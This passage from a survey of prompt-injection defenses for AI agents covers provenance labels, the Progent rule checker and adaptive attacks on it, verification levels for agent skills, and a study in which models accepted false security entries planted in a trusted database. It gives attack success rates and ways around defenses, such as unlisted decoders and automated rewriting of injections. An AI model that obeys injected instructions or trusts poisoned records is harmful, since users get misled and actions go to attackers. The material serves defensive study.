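The researchers tried 24 attacks. All succeeded without a defense, 15 succeeded against a keyword scanner, and none succeeded against the binding. The last result mainly shows that the program works as designed, because the system blocks every critical action after it has labeled something untrusted, regardless of the attack's wording.

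The system was tested on only three ordinary tasks. It wrongly blocked one, the payment of an invoice that the agent had read with text-recognition software. After someone cleared the invoice number, all three tasks succeeded. An agent that reads many scanned documents would need many such clearances.

The full check takes only about 0.07 milliseconds when an action depends on ten earlier results. Keeping the list of decoding tools complete is harder, and an attack that used an unlisted decoder succeeded. The system also treats output from other tools as trusted unless it depends on something untrusted, so ordinary text in emails and web pages would need its own labels.

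### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defense can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite earlier work that adapted attacks to twelve defenses and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Those defenses tried to make the model resist injections or to recognize hostile text. "Out-of-band" defenses, which check actions outside the model, had received much less testing of this kind.

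Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. They designed an adaptive attack to persuade this model to permit a harmful call. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suspect that disguising the instruction to fool the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent.

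| | ROPE | Decode-time binding | Progent, as tested by Narisetty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent model | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Attack success without the defense | 49.6% | 100% | 25.8% |
| Attack success with it | 0.3% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed without it | 46.7% | Not reported | 45.2% |
| Tasks completed with it | 36.7% | 2 of 3, or 3 of 3 after clearance | 27.1% |
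| Added cost | One model call per task | A fraction of a millisecond per check | About 15 times as many model calls |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since the benchmarks differ and Progent's completion rates are from runs under attack.

Progent's low figure under adaptive attack probably reflects a weak attack. Ma and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites each injection and keeps the most successful version, and it got past Progent more than 12% of the time with two of the agent models they tested. The same program had almost no effect on ROPE. This is good evidence for checking origins without a language model. However, an independent test would be more convincing, because several people helped create both ROPE and the attack program.

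All of these attacks assume that the labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues consider labeling a likely point of failure in practice. Systems usually trust whatever the user types, but users paste in text from elsewhere. One existing system treats text as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

### A signed skill is still unverified

Labeling a skill's instructions as untrusted data would defeat its purpose. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a client should treat every skill, whoever signed it, as untrusted code until someone has verified what it does. He compares trusting a signed skill to assuming that a signed program contains no malware, and notes that attackers have repeatedly exploited package managers that inferred trust from a package's origin.

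His proposal gives each skill one of four levels:

| Level | What it requires | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing; a signature makes no difference | Always |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of permissions | When the action isn't on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to do damage | When the action isn't on the list |
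| Formal | A computer-checked proof that the skill stays within its permissions | When the action isn't on the list |

Nobody can yet provide the proof that the last level requires. A level applies only to the exact copy that someone reviewed, so any edit requires a new review. The agent can't raise a skill's level during a session.

Verification is meant to reduce approval prompts, since only unverified skills would need one for every irreversible action. But "declared" still relies on one person's judgment. If a malicious skill deceives the reviewer, the client will allow everything on the skill's list without an approval prompt.

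The "tested" level is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. The test checks that a log of approved actions matches what actually changed. In 27,000 simulated runs, it caught every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms, but those faults were of the kinds it was built to catch, such as a change missing from the log. A skill that writes harmful text to an approved file passes, and one that reads private data and leaks it may pass too.

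Signatures also let a client refuse everything a signer approved if that signer turns out to be untrustworthy. Metere says that existing methods for revoking certificates would largely carry over from other software, but removing a skill from a session already under way remains an open problem.

### False facts in a trusted store

Signatures, labels and permissions don't establish whether a text is true. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone puts false facts into a database that agents trust. The study used a database with 42 million entries describing how the parts of a company's software fit together. Some of the false entries described a security function that didn't exist.

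They then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the software had protection against a common attack. In all 269 valid trials, the model looked up the false entry and concluded that the software was protected, although a few answers added caveats. Acceptance of the false entry fell to between 3% and 55% when the researchers instead asked three of the models for a general security analysis. Models also rejected crude fakes with suspicious names.

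GPT-5.1 always accepted the false entry when it came from a tool, but never when it appeared as text in the user's message.

In another test, the researchers changed a real entry so that it appeared to have passed a security review. The company's usual process had created the entry, so its origin was still genuine. Three models accepted the change in 96.6–100% of trials, even when they saw the old and new versions side by side. A record of the entry's origin would have helped only if it also showed who had changed each field.

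Telling the models to be careful had no effect. Checking a second source reduced acceptance from 100% to between 0 and 25%, and read-only access removed the direct way to plant false entries. ROPE similarly requires that an agent write only values from accepted sources into the records it trusts. Without such a rule, hostile text could enter a trusted record and later count as trusted.

### The case for signing more inputs

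Wider signing would help agents complete tasks they now have to refuse. If the electricity company signed its bills, ROPE could accept the account number once the user named the company as a source. Ma and colleagues suggest using signatures and authenticated interfaces in this way. This would mostly make ROPE more useful rather than more secure, since it already blocks payments to unknown accounts.

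Signatures could also support claims inside a document or database. Anyone with write access could mark an entry as reviewed by the security team, but only someone with the team's key could sign the review. The client would have to check the signature and pin the reviewed version, or an entry edited later could keep its old approval.

Most of the web will probably stay unsigned. Package registries can encourage or require signing, yet only a few percent of packages have attestations, and the web has no comparable registry. A website's certificate identifies the site but not the author of a comment on it. ROPE therefore treats a whole web page or file as untrusted unless it can trace all the content to an authenticated source, even when the user has named the page. According to Ma and colleagues, platforms vary in how well they record where content comes from, and the agent's software has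 to preserve that information until the agent acts.

An agent that refused every unsigned page would be useless for research. Labeling the pages as untrusted lets the agent read them, but some tasks require untrusted text to trigger an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding the meeting to the calendar. Current systems often ask the user to approve such actions, which brings back approval fatigue.

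Labels also don't protect the answer the agent gives its user. In 23 of the 51 attacks that got past ROPE, the agent recommended the hotel the attacker was promoting, and there was no tool call to block.
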